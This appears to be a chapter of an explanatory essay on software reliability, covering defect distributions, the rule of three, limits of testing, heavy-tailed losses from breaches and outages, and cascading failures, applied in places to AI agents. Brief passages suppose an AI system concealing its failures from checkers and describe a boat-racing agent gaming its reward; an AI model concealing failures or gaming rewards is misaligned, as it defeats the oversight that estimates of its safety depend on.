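Other researchers have counted how many defects each part of a program contains. If most defects are in a few parts, developers might find the dangerous ones by looking there. The standard study, *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000), covers two releases of a telephone-switching system. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) repeated it on three other telecommunications projects, and *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeated it on five releases of another telecommunications product.

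All three studies divided the software into modules, the separate units that make up a large system, and compared the defects found before and after release.

| Study | Pre-release defects in the worst 20% of modules | Post-release defects in the worst modules | Pre-release defects in modules that had none after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson | About 60% | 80% and 100% (worst 10%) | 77% and 93% |
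| Andersson and Runeson | 63% to 70% | 80% to 88% (worst 20%) | 13% to 36% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues | 63% to 80% | 58% to 81% (worst 20%) | 2% to 26% |

In all the studies, a minority of modules contained most of the defects. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the 20% of modules with the most defects before release made up only 23% to 39% of the code.

The studies differ on whether defects appear in the same modules before and after release. In the original study, most of the defects testers found before release were in modules that caused no trouble afterwards. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, call this result "especially devastating" for attempts to predict which modules will fail in use. In both replications, modules with many defects before release tended to have more afterwards too.

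The studies counted post-release defects differently, but this doesn't explain the disagreement. Fenton and Ohlsson included the first year of operation, while Galinac Grbac and colleagues had only the results of tests at customers' sites. Adding defects from operation could only lower the 2013 study's percentages in the last column. That would move them further from Fenton and Ohlsson's.

A better explanation is that the projects tested their modules unevenly. Fenton and Neil suggest that a module with many early defects may have been tested thoroughly enough to remove them all, while a module with few may have had hardly any testing. They had no data on testing effort to check this. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite another project in which modules that looked fine in testing contained 94% of the defects found in the field. The same developers' next project didn't show this pattern, and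 the researchers who studied both attributed the difference to how much testing and reviewing the developers had done.

A large number of early failures can mean that a module is bad or that somebody examined it properly, and a small number is just as ambiguous. Eight of the ten releases and projects support the pessimistic reading, but all ten come from telecommunications.

Walkinshaw and Minku studied a much wider range of software, 100 active projects on GitHub. They identified bug fixes by searching programmers' notes for the words "bug" and "fix", then checked which files each fix had changed. On average, the most frequently fixed 20% of files were involved in about 80% of the fixes, which matches the 80/20 rule. But most fixes changed several files. In the median project, the fixes that make up this 80% changed 32% of all the files, and in a quarter of projects they changed more than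 47%.

Walkinshaw and Minku suspect that many of the often-fixed files aren't especially defective. Programmers may just have to adjust them whenever they repair something elsewhere, because the files are connected to so many others. Jones suspects another cause, that people run some code far more than the rest and so encounter more of its defects. In Shape of Code's *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026), Jones had two AI coding agents group the files of a few of these projects by what the files do, to see whether the fixes clustered in the same way. The agents found a mild correlation at best. Both noted that the data don't include each file's age, which matters because programmers have had more time to fix older files. Jones concludes that without the ages, these data can't support any reliable claim about an 80/20 split.

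None of these studies measured how often each defect causes a failure. A module with fifty defects from the 5,000-year class causes fewer failures than one with a single defect from the 19-month class, so knowing where the defects are isn't enough to predict where failures will come from.

### The rule of three

If most of the remaining defects rarely cause failures, a program may run for a long time without failing. How much does that clean record prove?

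Suppose that a program fails on each trial with the same unknown probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. A trial could be one calculation, one flight or one task for an AI agent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find an upper bound on *p*, look for the value at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

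Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, after *n* independent trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is about 3/*n*. If the true probability were higher, *n* trials would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

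A thousand clean trials therefore give a bound of 3 in 1,000. They don't show that the program fails less than once in 1,000 trials, since a program that fails exactly that often would pass the test 37% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to 4.6 in 1,000, so Littlewood says it takes about 4,600 clean trials to show that a safety system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 46,000 to show that it fails at most once in 10,000.

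The bound is much less reassuring when people use a system more than its developers tested it. If an AI agent completes 10,000 test tasks without an alignment failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If customers then give it 100 million tasks of the same kind, the clean record is compatible with as many as 30,000 failures. The record also doesn't show how bad those failures would be, because testing produced none to examine.

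Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem from the other end and ask how long a program with a clean record will keep it. They assume that failures arrive at random at a constant rate and that the observer knows nothing about that rate beforehand. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is then

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000, but only about a 9% chance of getting through the next 10,000. Someone with good reasons to trust the program can start from a more favorable assumption. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that for a 1,000-hour test to leave an observer expecting an even chance of a million hours without failure, the observer essentially has to believe the program is that reliable before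 the test begins.

### A million years of testing

Some systems need failure rates so low that no ordinary test could confirm them. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a civil aircraft requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft also has many other critical systems.

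*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would average about ten billion hours between failures. The table shows how long engineers would have to wait, on average, to see a single failure.

| Copies running at the same time | Expected wait for one failure |
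|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system is this reliable would take about three times as long, with no failures. Butler and Finelli note that developers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such expensive systems. A million copies would accumulate ten billion hours in about 14 months, but the product has usually been released by the time that many are running.

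Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could do better by extrapolating from the bugs they fix. They used data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who had removed the bugs from six small programs one at a time. The first recorded version of one program failed on 98% of its inputs, the third on 0.26% and the sixth on 0.08%. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to these failure rates and assumed that the improvement would continue at the same pace. If the program processed ten inputs a second, its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

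The obstacle is smaller for systems that act rarely and engineers can test quickly. In Butler and Finelli's calculations, if a system receives one input a day in use and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. With one input a month, it drops to 16 days. They warn that these figures are optimistic because slow systems usually take longer to process each input.

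In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their 1993 paper and say that faster computers now let developers simulate far more testing. They say that the limit to what anyone can establish about software before it is used depends on the system and the evidence, and they reject the idea of one fixed limit, which other writers had attributed to them. They still think that some requirements are well beyond the limit, and they found that some had become stricter. The protection system of one proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for an earlier reactor.

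### Three assumptions behind the bound

More computing power can increase *n*, but the rule of three also needs independent trials, unchanged conditions and someone who notices every failure.

Running the same test twice does not give two independent trials. Littlewood explains that a program that fails on a particular input will usually fail on it every time until somebody removes the defect. Likewise, a program that handles an input correctly will usually keep doing so. Running 100 tests 100 times each is therefore much closer to 100 trials than to 10,000, so the right bound is 3%, not 0.03%.

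Even a large and varied set of tests can miss the inputs that fail most often. In a June 2026 post on Shape of Code, Jones discusses a program, written by one of Anthropic's Claude models, that gave 421 wrong answers on a million random inputs. The spacing of the wrong answers fits a model in which a tenth of the inputs produce a wrong answer about once in 480 cases and the rest about once in 2,700. A test set that happened to leave out that tenth would make the program look more reliable than it is.

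Conditions in use also have to match those in the test. The payroll program with the leap-year defect can run every day for three years without a mistake. That is 1,095 clean trials, and the rule of three puts the chance of failure on any given day below 0.3%. Yet the program is certain to fail on 29 February. The rule applies only to days like those in the trials, which did not include a 29 February.

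In the mailing-list exchange where Jones described the IBM data, the safety researcher Peter Ladkin discusses a similar case, in which software is tested before the year 2000 and used after it. His remedy is to test both situations. This works for changes engineers foresee, but he knows of no general remedy for the ones they don't, such as a hidden dependence on satellite-navigation signals in a library somebody else wrote. Differences between users can matter as much as differences between dates. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that an operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they say nobody can yet test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it will be in another.

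A repair also changes the conditions, because it may introduce a new defect, and there is no limit on how much worse that could make the program. Littlewood says the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the clean trials since the last fix. If a product changes every week, its record never gets longer than a week, unless its developers have another reason to think each change was safe.

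Finally, the bound depends on how many failures are noticed. If the people or programs checking the results catch only a fraction *c* of failures, the same derivation gives an upper bound of about 3/(*c* × *n*). After 10,000 apparently clean trials, a checker that catches every failure supports a bound of 0.03%, while one that catches a tenth of them supports only 0.3%. As *c* approaches zero, the bound becomes too high to rule anything out, which matters a great deal if an AI system might conceal its failures. Littlewood and Strigini made a related point about ordinary software in 2011. When simulation makes it easy to run many tests, the number of trials is no longer the main concern, and people have to ask whether they can trust the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are correct.

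### Other reasons to trust a program

Some programs have very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But developers can't establish beforehand through testing that a program is this reliable, so they also rely on other evidence, most of which is weaker than it looks.

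A good track record with earlier products can give some confidence in a new one. Littlewood and Strigini treat each project as an independent trial and start from complete ignorance about the development method's chance of success. After *n* successes in *n* projects, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, so the next product still has about an 8% chance of missing its target. This calculation also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted way to measure that similarity.

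Another approach is to have separate teams write the same program and choose each answer by a vote among the versions. If the versions failed independently, three programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would all fail together only once in a billion inputs. Littlewood reports that in experiments the failures aren't independent, partly because programmers make similar mistakes and partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Jones found the same problem in AI-written programs. Fourteen of them, including one in Rust and one in Pascal, each gave 421 wrong answers on the same million inputs. When Jones ran the Rust and Pascal programs on new sets of inputs, their totals of wrong answers never differed by more than two, which suggests that they contain nearly the same mistake.

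A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification without endless trials. But if the specification is wrong, a program that meets it will still do the wrong thing. The boat-racing agent that Narayanan and Kapoor describe did what its designers had rewarded, so a proof that it maximized points would not have ensured that it finished the race.

Littlewood is more hopeful about pairing a complicated system with a simple backup, as at Sizewell B, an English nuclear power station. Its main protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. Experts who weighed all the evidence agreed that it supported a rate of at most one failure in 1,000 demands for the main system, but not the original target of one in 10,000. A reassessment of the rest of the plant found that one in 1,000 was enough.

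Engineers might have good grounds to think that a simple backup is perfect, though nobody would believe that of 100,000 lines of software. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any design flaw. If the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup is flawed, the chance that both systems fail on a given demand is at most 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure. The method suits a reactor because a simple device can make it safe by shutting it down. An aircraft's flight controls have no equivalent safe action, because they have to keep working until the aircraft lands.

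## Why a few failures account for most of the cost

Knowing how often a program fails isn't enough to predict what the failures will cost. If every failure cost about the same, an engineer could multiply the expected number of failures by the average cost so far. When losses are heavy-tailed, that average is usually too low, because much of the cost comes from failures so rare that they probably haven't happened yet. Data breaches, cyber incidents and IT projects all seem to have heavy-tailed losses, although researchers disagree about how heavy the tails are.

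### The Pareto distribution

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the *Pareto distribution*, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied the distribution of wealth in the 1890s. If every loss is at least *m*, the probability that a loss *X* is greater than *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α.

The number α (alpha) is the *tail exponent*. Losses above $2 million are half as common as losses above $1 million when α is 1, and a quarter as common when α is 2, so a lower α means a heavier tail. Statisticians also call this kind of tail a *power law*.

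To find the mean loss, start with *m*, which every loss reaches, and add the probability of exceeding each higher value:

mean = *m* + ∫ (*m*/*x*)^α d*x* (from *m* to infinity) = *m* + *m*/(α − 1) = α*m*/(α − 1).

This works only if α is greater than 1. If α is 1 or less, the integral grows without limit, so the mean is infinite. For example, if α = 1 and *m* = $1,000, losses between $1,000 and $10,000 add about $2,300 to the mean. Losses between $10,000 and $100,000 are a tenth as common but ten times as large, so they also add about $2,300, as does every tenfold band after that. If α is below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

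No company can lose an infinite amount of money. In practice, an infinite mean indicates that the average of past losses will keep jumping upwards as larger losses arrive, limited only by the size of the largest possible loss.

### An example with a finite mean

Suppose each failure of a system costs at least $1,000 and α is 1.1. The median loss is $1,000 × 2^(1/1.1), or about $1,900. The mean is 1.1 × $1,000/0.1 = $11,000, nearly six times as much. About 93% of failures cost less than the mean.

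Losses above *x* account for a fraction (*m*/*x*)^(α − 1) of the expected cost. The table compares this fraction with the fraction of failures that cause losses above *x*.

| Loss greater than | Share of failures | Share of expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 13 | 79% |
| $100,000 | 1 in 158 | 63% |
| $1 million | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| $1 billion | 1 in 4 million | 25% |

If the system's owner counts any failure that costs less than $100,000 as benign, then 99.4% of failures are benign, and step 4 of the argument is true of this system. But the other 0.6% account for 63% of the expected cost.

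### Why a short record looks too cheap

Suppose the owner doesn't know any of this and averages the cost of the first 100 failures. There is a 95% chance that none of them cost more than $1 million, in which case the average leaves out the losses that make up half the expected cost.

In half of all records of 100 failures, the largest loss is below about $92,000. If the largest loss is exactly $92,000, the 100 failures will cost about $4,900 each on average, less than half the true mean. The average approaches the true mean slowly as the number of failures grows. For 10,000 failures, the median largest loss is about $6 million, and the corresponding average is about $7,000. For a million failures, the corresponding average is still only about $8,400.

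The sample average is unbiased in the technical sense. If thousands of owners each averaged 100 failures, the average of their answers would be close to $11,000. But most of the answers would be too low, and a few would be far too high, because one $10 million failure among 100 adds $100,000 to the average. An owner with a single record will therefore usually underestimate the mean, and won't be able to tell from the record.

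If the harm from alignment failures is heavy-tailed, an estimate made by averaging the first few hundred will probably be too low, even if nobody has hidden or miscounted anything.

### Stolen and exposed records

Data breaches are useful for studying heavy tails because laws often require organisations to disclose them and the number of personal records exposed gives a common measure of size. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 breaches from 2000 to November 2008, mainly in the United States. Above about 70,000 records, the sizes fit a Pareto distribution with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. The largest breach exposed more than 90 million records held by the retailer TJX.

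An α of 0.7 implies an infinite mean. It also implies that total losses grow faster than the number of breaches, because a longer period offers more chances of an enormous one. Maillart and Sornette calculate that the total grows roughly with the 1.4th power of time, so doubling the period would multiply it by about 2.6, even if breaches happened at a steady rate. They found no difference in the distribution between businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

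Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) used more data and estimated an even heavier tail in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*. They combined two databases and analysed the 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between January 2007 and April 2015. These were fewer than 10% of the breaches in the data but contained about 99% of the exposed records. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015.

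Neither database is complete. Wheatley and colleagues excluded almost 40% of the breaches they collected because their sizes were unknown. Maillart and Sornette argue that small breaches are badly underrecorded, since criminals had compromised huge numbers of home computers and hardly any of the resulting thefts appear in the data. Counting the missing small breaches would make large breaches an even smaller fraction of the total, without changing the shape of the tail.

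### Losses in money

*Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) cites one model in which the cost of a breach rises with the 0.76th power of the number of records, so a breach ten times as large costs about 5.8 times as much. Under that model, the tail is somewhat lighter for costs than for records, since an α of 0.7 for records becomes 0.7/0.76, or about 0.92, for dollars.

Direct measurements of financial losses give similar figures. In *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, Eling and Wirfs (2019) identified cyber incidents in a database of operational losses, which companies suffer when processes, staff or systems fail or when outside events harm them. In an earlier presentation of the project, *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk* (2015), they counted 994 cyber incidents among 22,075 losses between 1971 and 2009. They used the peaks-over-threshold method,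 which models losses above a high threshold separately from the rest, to distinguish "cyber risks of daily life" from "extreme cyber risks". They concluded that human behaviour is the main source of cyber risk.

*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) estimated tail exponents for incidents since 2001, using a later version of that database, SAS OpRisk, and a larger one, Advisen. It separated malicious incidents, such as hacking, from negligent ones, such as system errors and accidental disclosures.

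In Advisen, the 357 negligent incidents with a known cost had a median loss of $120,000 and a mean of $15.2 million. Three quarters of them cost less than about $610,000. The estimated α was 0.64 for these incidents and 0.90 for malicious ones. In SAS, the estimates were 1.15 for negligent incidents and 0.97 for malicious ones.

These estimates are rough because a tail contains few losses by definition. The estimate of 0.64 comes from 34 incidents (95% range 0.33 to 0.94), and the estimate of 1.15 comes from 43 (95% range 0.66 to 1.64). So the SAS data can't show whether the mean loss from negligence is finite.

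Advisen also has financial loss figures for only 2% of its negligent incidents. If companies disclose costs mainly when they are large, the typical incident costs less than the reported median. Eling and colleagues looked for this kind of bias by comparing incidents from before and after American states required firms to disclose breaches. They found no clear change in size. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only breaches of personal data.

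The same concentration appears among the worst incidents. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020) covers the 100 largest cyber incidents of the previous five years, which cost $18 billion in reported losses. According to the news site Cybersecurity Dive, only five companies lost more than $1 billion each: Facebook, Experian, Equifax, Merck and FedEx. Those five therefore account for at least 28% of the total.

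### Late projects and power cuts

Heavy tails also occur without attackers. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, 4,677 of which had both estimated and actual costs. Among those, the median project cost exactly what its managers had estimated. On average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, and the worst cost 280 times its estimate.

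Above twice the estimate, the ratios fit a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.3. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report 2.3 because they use the exponent of the probability density, which is always one higher than the tail exponent. Part of the far tail is even heavier, since α fell below 1 when they fitted only the projects above a cut-off somewhere between 7 and 19 times the estimate.

Actual overruns may be worse, since the data omit cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to take part. But a project that far exceeds its budget doesn't always lose an extreme amount of money. The largest overrun relative to budget was on a small customisation job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

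Power outages have a similar distribution. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) includes data on 211 American blackouts from 1984 to 2002. The average blackout cut off about 250,000 customers, but the largest cut off 7.5 million. The paper's best estimate of α, based on the 59 largest blackouts, is again 1.3.

| What was measured | Period | Fitted tail | α | Source |
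|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records exposed in breaches | 2000–2008 | Pareto | 0.7 | Maillart and Sornette |
| Records exposed in breaches | 2007–2015 | Pareto with a maximum | 0.57 falling to 0.37 | Wheatley and colleagues |
| Cost of malicious cyber incidents | From 2001 | Pareto | 0.90 and 0.97 | Eling and colleagues |
| Cost of negligent cyber incidents | From 2001 | Pareto | 0.64 and 1.15 | Eling and colleagues |
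| IT projects' actual cost divided by estimate | 2002–2014 | Pareto | 1.3 | Flyvbjerg and colleagues |
| Customers cut off in blackouts | 1984–2002 | Pareto | 1.3 | Clauset and colleagues |

If an α of 1.3 held for all losses, the largest 1% would account for about 35% of the total. With an α of 1.1, they would account for 66%. If α were below 1, their share would depend on how large a loss can get.

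Most figures from 2025 and 2026 are totals or averages, which can't show the shape of a tail. Rustam Jamilov, Hélène Rey and Ahmed Tahoun measured cyber risk from the earnings calls of more than 14,000 listed firms between 2003 and 2025. In their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk* (2026), they give a back-of-the-envelope estimate of around $1 trillion a year for the global cost of exposure to cyber risk. In *CyRISK*, Eling, Haeusle and colleagues (2026) use a model based on market prices rather than recorded losses. They calculate that cyber risk at its peak would have added about a quarter to the capital shortfall that a conventional stress test finds for banks.

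Even the typical loss is hard to estimate. *Estimating Cyber Loss Magnitude*, a post by the security company mnemonic, compares several 2025 industry reports. Verizon reported a median ransomware payment of $115,000, while Sophos reported $1 million. If two large surveys differ ninefold on the median, we should put little trust in averages from either as a guide to the most extreme losses.

### Power law or lognormal

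Several of these tails might not be power laws. The main alternative is the *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. It tends to arise when many independent factors multiply together. A lognormal can look much like a Pareto distribution over the observed range, but further out its tail falls faster and faster relative to the Pareto's, and its mean is always finite.

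Edwards and colleagues fitted more than 20 distributions to the sizes of 2,253 American breaches from 2005 to September 2015, and only the lognormal passed their test of fit. However, the largest breaches, which matter most for the total, don't lie on the fitted curve. Edwards and colleagues consider the tail of their lognormal indistinguishable from the power law that Maillart and Sornette reported.

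Clauset and colleagues show how easily researchers mistake other distributions for power laws. The traditional method is to plot the data with logarithmic scales on both axes and look for a straight line, whose slope gives the exponent. Many other distributions also look roughly straight on such a plot, and fitting the line by eye or by ordinary regression can give a badly wrong exponent. When Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with a true α of 1.5, one common version of the method estimated α at about 0.4. On real losses, that error would make a finite mean appear infinite.

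They recommend estimating α by maximum likelihood, testing whether a power law fits, and then comparing it with the alternatives. When they did this with 24 datasets suspected of following power laws, 17 were consistent with one. But they could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24. They say the two distributions are so similar over realistic ranges that telling them apart takes an extremely large dataset.

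The estimated exponent also depends on the range of data used. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) compares the results of Clauset and colleagues with an earlier set of estimates by Newman. Eleven phenomena appear in both, but the exponents for some of them differ, partly because the researchers chose different cut-offs for where the tail begins.

The study of IT projects has some of the best evidence against a lognormal of any study in the table. Flyvbjerg and colleagues followed the procedure that Clauset and colleagues recommend, and their data were consistent with a power law but not with a lognormal. It is still unclear which of the two fits breaches better.

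We can see what depends on the answer by finding the lognormal distribution that gives the same chances as the earlier example of losing more than $10,000 and more than $1 million.

| Loss greater than | Pareto | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 13 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 158 | 1 in 106 |
| $1 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 86,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 2 billion |

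Among 1,000 failures, the owner should expect about six losses above $100,000 if losses follow the Pareto distribution and nine if they follow the lognormal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But billion-dollar losses are about 500 times as likely under the Pareto. The risk of catastrophe therefore depends heavily on which distribution is right, and the owner can't determine that from ordinary failures.

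The choice makes much less difference to whether a few failures account for most of the total. Edwards and colleagues' lognormal for malicious breaches has a median of 3,141 records, but its fitted parameters imply a mean of about 680,000, with the largest 1% of breaches accounting for about 83% of the expected total. That share is higher than in the Pareto example because their lognormal is extremely spread out.

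A lognormal distribution this wide also makes short-term trends hard to distinguish from chance. One industry report implied that the number of exposed records had risen by 282% in a year. When Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches with no trend, 17.6% of year-to-year changes were rises at least that large.

Some data also point to a lighter tail. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analyses cybercrime complaints to the French Gendarmerie, a national police force, and finds a heavy tail but a finite expected loss, so cyber losses do not always have an infinite mean. The complaints include many small victims who would never appear in a database of newsworthy incidents.

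### When the system limits the loss

An organisation can't lose more records than it holds. With a maximum loss, the mean is finite whatever the shape of the tail, but its value may depend heavily on the maximum. The next table keeps the $1,000 minimum and sets any loss above the maximum equal to the maximum.

| Maximum loss | Mean loss if α = 1.1 | Mean loss if α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $6,000 | $24,000 |
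| $1 billion | $8,500 | $208,000 |
| $1 trillion | $9,700 | $1.7 million |
| None | $11,000 | Infinite |

When α is 1.1, raising the maximum from a million dollars to a trillion increases the mean by less than two thirds. When α is 0.7, the tail is so heavy that the same increase multiplies the mean by about 70, so we can say very little about the mean without knowing the maximum.

Wheatley and colleagues found strong statistical evidence of a maximum breach size. In the version of their model with a constant α and maximum, α is 0.47 and the maximum is 152 million records, so the average large breach exposes 3.1 million records. Doubling the maximum would raise that average by 44%. In their preferred version, the maximum had reached about 200 million by 2015, and they expected it to grow by half over the next five years.

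The estimated maximum was far too low. A 2013 breach at Yahoo, as Eling, Ibragimov and Ning note, exposed nearly 3 billion accounts, about 15 times the estimate. The breach happened before Wheatley and colleagues did their analysis, but its full extent became public only in 2017. Wheatley and colleagues had warned that the limit might not hold, pointing out that Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion users. The largest possible breach depended on the amount of data in the largest systems, and past breaches were a poor guide to that amount.

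Hanson's case for limited damage from AI relies on a ceiling of this kind, set by the size of a single AI venture. The breach data partly support this, because the largest losses depend on the size of the organisation. But Maillart and Sornette estimate that these losses grow faster than the organisation does, so that an organisation with ten times as many employees can lose about 20 times as many records.

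Losses can also spread from one organisation to another, and such cascades make some connected systems prone to heavy tails. The maximum loss then depends on the whole network.

### Hackers, managers and lost laptops

None of these datasets isolates the losses that software defects cause. Breach databases combine hacking with carelessness and faulty programs. Project overruns can result from bad estimates and changing requirements as well as technical mistakes. This weakens any inference from these tails to the tail for defects. For example, hackers look for valuable data, so their attacks might have a heavier tail than accidents.

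Comparing malicious and negligent incidents suggests that the tail would still be heavy without hackers. Negligent incidents have a heavier tail of financial losses than malicious ones in Advisen and a lighter one in SAS, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning suggest that an internal mistake can expose data throughout a system, while an attacker usually has a particular target, but they admit that there is no strong academic evidence for this explanation. For operational losses in SAS unrelated to cyber risk, they estimated α at 1.11 for negligence and 1.05 for malicious acts, so those losses have heavy tails too.

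But negligence is a much broader category than defects. Of the 1,412 negligent breaches that Edwards and colleagues studied, about two thirds involved lost, discarded or stolen computers, storage media or paper files. The rest were accidental disclosures, such as a file on a public website or an email to the wrong person. Software defects probably caused some of these disclosures, but the categories don't show how many.

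An attack may also depend on a defect, since hackers often get in through a mistake in the code. It would help to trace each defect to the losses it caused, but Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cyber Risk* why this is difficult. Security experts keep public lists of vulnerabilities in order to fix them, so the lists don't record what each one cost its victims. Insurance claims don't fill the gap, because cyber policies mostly cover malicious attacks, while accidental failures usually fall under ordinary liability insurance.

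The databases also leave out most small failures. SAS includes only losses above $100,000, and the others rely mostly on incidents that became public. There could be millions of unrecorded trivial failures alongside the thousands of expensive incidents, so these data can't refute step 4. They are relevant to step 5, the claim that the total risk is small, because for stolen records, cyber losses, IT projects and power cuts, you can't infer much about the total from a low typical loss. Losses from defects alone might have a lighter tail, but none of these researchers had the record needed to show that, which would list what individual defects cost, including the worst ones.

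## How connected systems turn small defects into large losses

Large blackouts usually start small. A few power lines fail, the electricity they carried shifts to other lines, and some of those overload and fail too. *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues, 2006) describes this as the main way blackouts become widespread. The damage done by the first fault depends heavily on the system around it.

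### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His book *Normal Accidents* describes risky systems along two dimensions. *Interactive complexity* is the potential for parts of a system to affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see or quickly understand. *Coupling* is how quickly trouble in one component spreads to others. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a problem spreads before anyone can work out what is wrong.

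Perrow argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and that nobody should build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious. In his view, extra safeguards don't solve the problem because they add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

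Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that example but find Perrow too pessimistic. They say he considers only one remedy, adding backups, when designers can also remove hazards or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control loosens the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting how the sectors interact, and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

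Other researchers had used air traffic control as evidence against Perrow because they considered it complex and tightly coupled, yet very safe. Dulac and colleagues reply that it is neither complex nor tightly coupled. Such disagreement makes Perrow's theory hard to test, since its defenders can always reclassify a safe system as loosely coupled. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, quotes an earlier critic's complaint about "the absence of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling".

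A few researchers have tried to supply such criteria. Sammarco describes a study by Wolf that scored oil refineries by their numbers of processing units, pipes and junctions. The complex, tightly coupled refineries had more fires, explosions and accidental releases, as Perrow would predict, but the score works only for refineries. In Sammarco's own experiment, 32 people operated simulated lighting controls and found the more complex version less predictable and harder to use. However, the experiment measured confusion, which is only one step towards an accident.

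### How a cascade grows

A simple model describes coupling with one number. Suppose that each failure triggers *m* others on average, each of those triggers *m* more, and so on. Starting from a single failure, the expected total is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*),

as long as *m* is less than 1. The table also gives the chances of a large cascade, assuming that the number of failures each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of random events) and that the system never runs out of components.

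| *m* | Average total | Median total | Chance of at least 100 failures | Chance of at least 10,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 60 billion | Practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 1 in 57 | Practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 600 |

The typical cascade hardly changes as *m* rises. Even at *m* = 0.99, half of all cascades end after one or two failures, so someone who had seen only a few might think the system was safe.

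Large cascades become more common as *m* approaches 1 because they are less likely to die out early. When *m* is 0.5, the expected number of new failures halves at every step, so cascades soon end. When *m* is 1, each failure triggers one more on average, and a cascade ends only if every failure in a step happens to trigger none, which is less likely the more failures there are in that step. Dobson and colleagues note that cascade sizes then follow a power law. Its tail exponent α is 0.5, so half of the cascades that reach any large size go on to reach four times that size.

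*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) explains that when *m* is just below 1, the power law holds only up to a cut-off. In the version used for the table, the cut-off is roughly 2/(1 − *m*)², or about 200 failures when *m* is 0.9 and 20,000 when it is 0.99. When *m* is above 1, a cascade may spread until it runs out of components. At an *m* of 1.2, 31% of single failures start a cascade that spreads this far.

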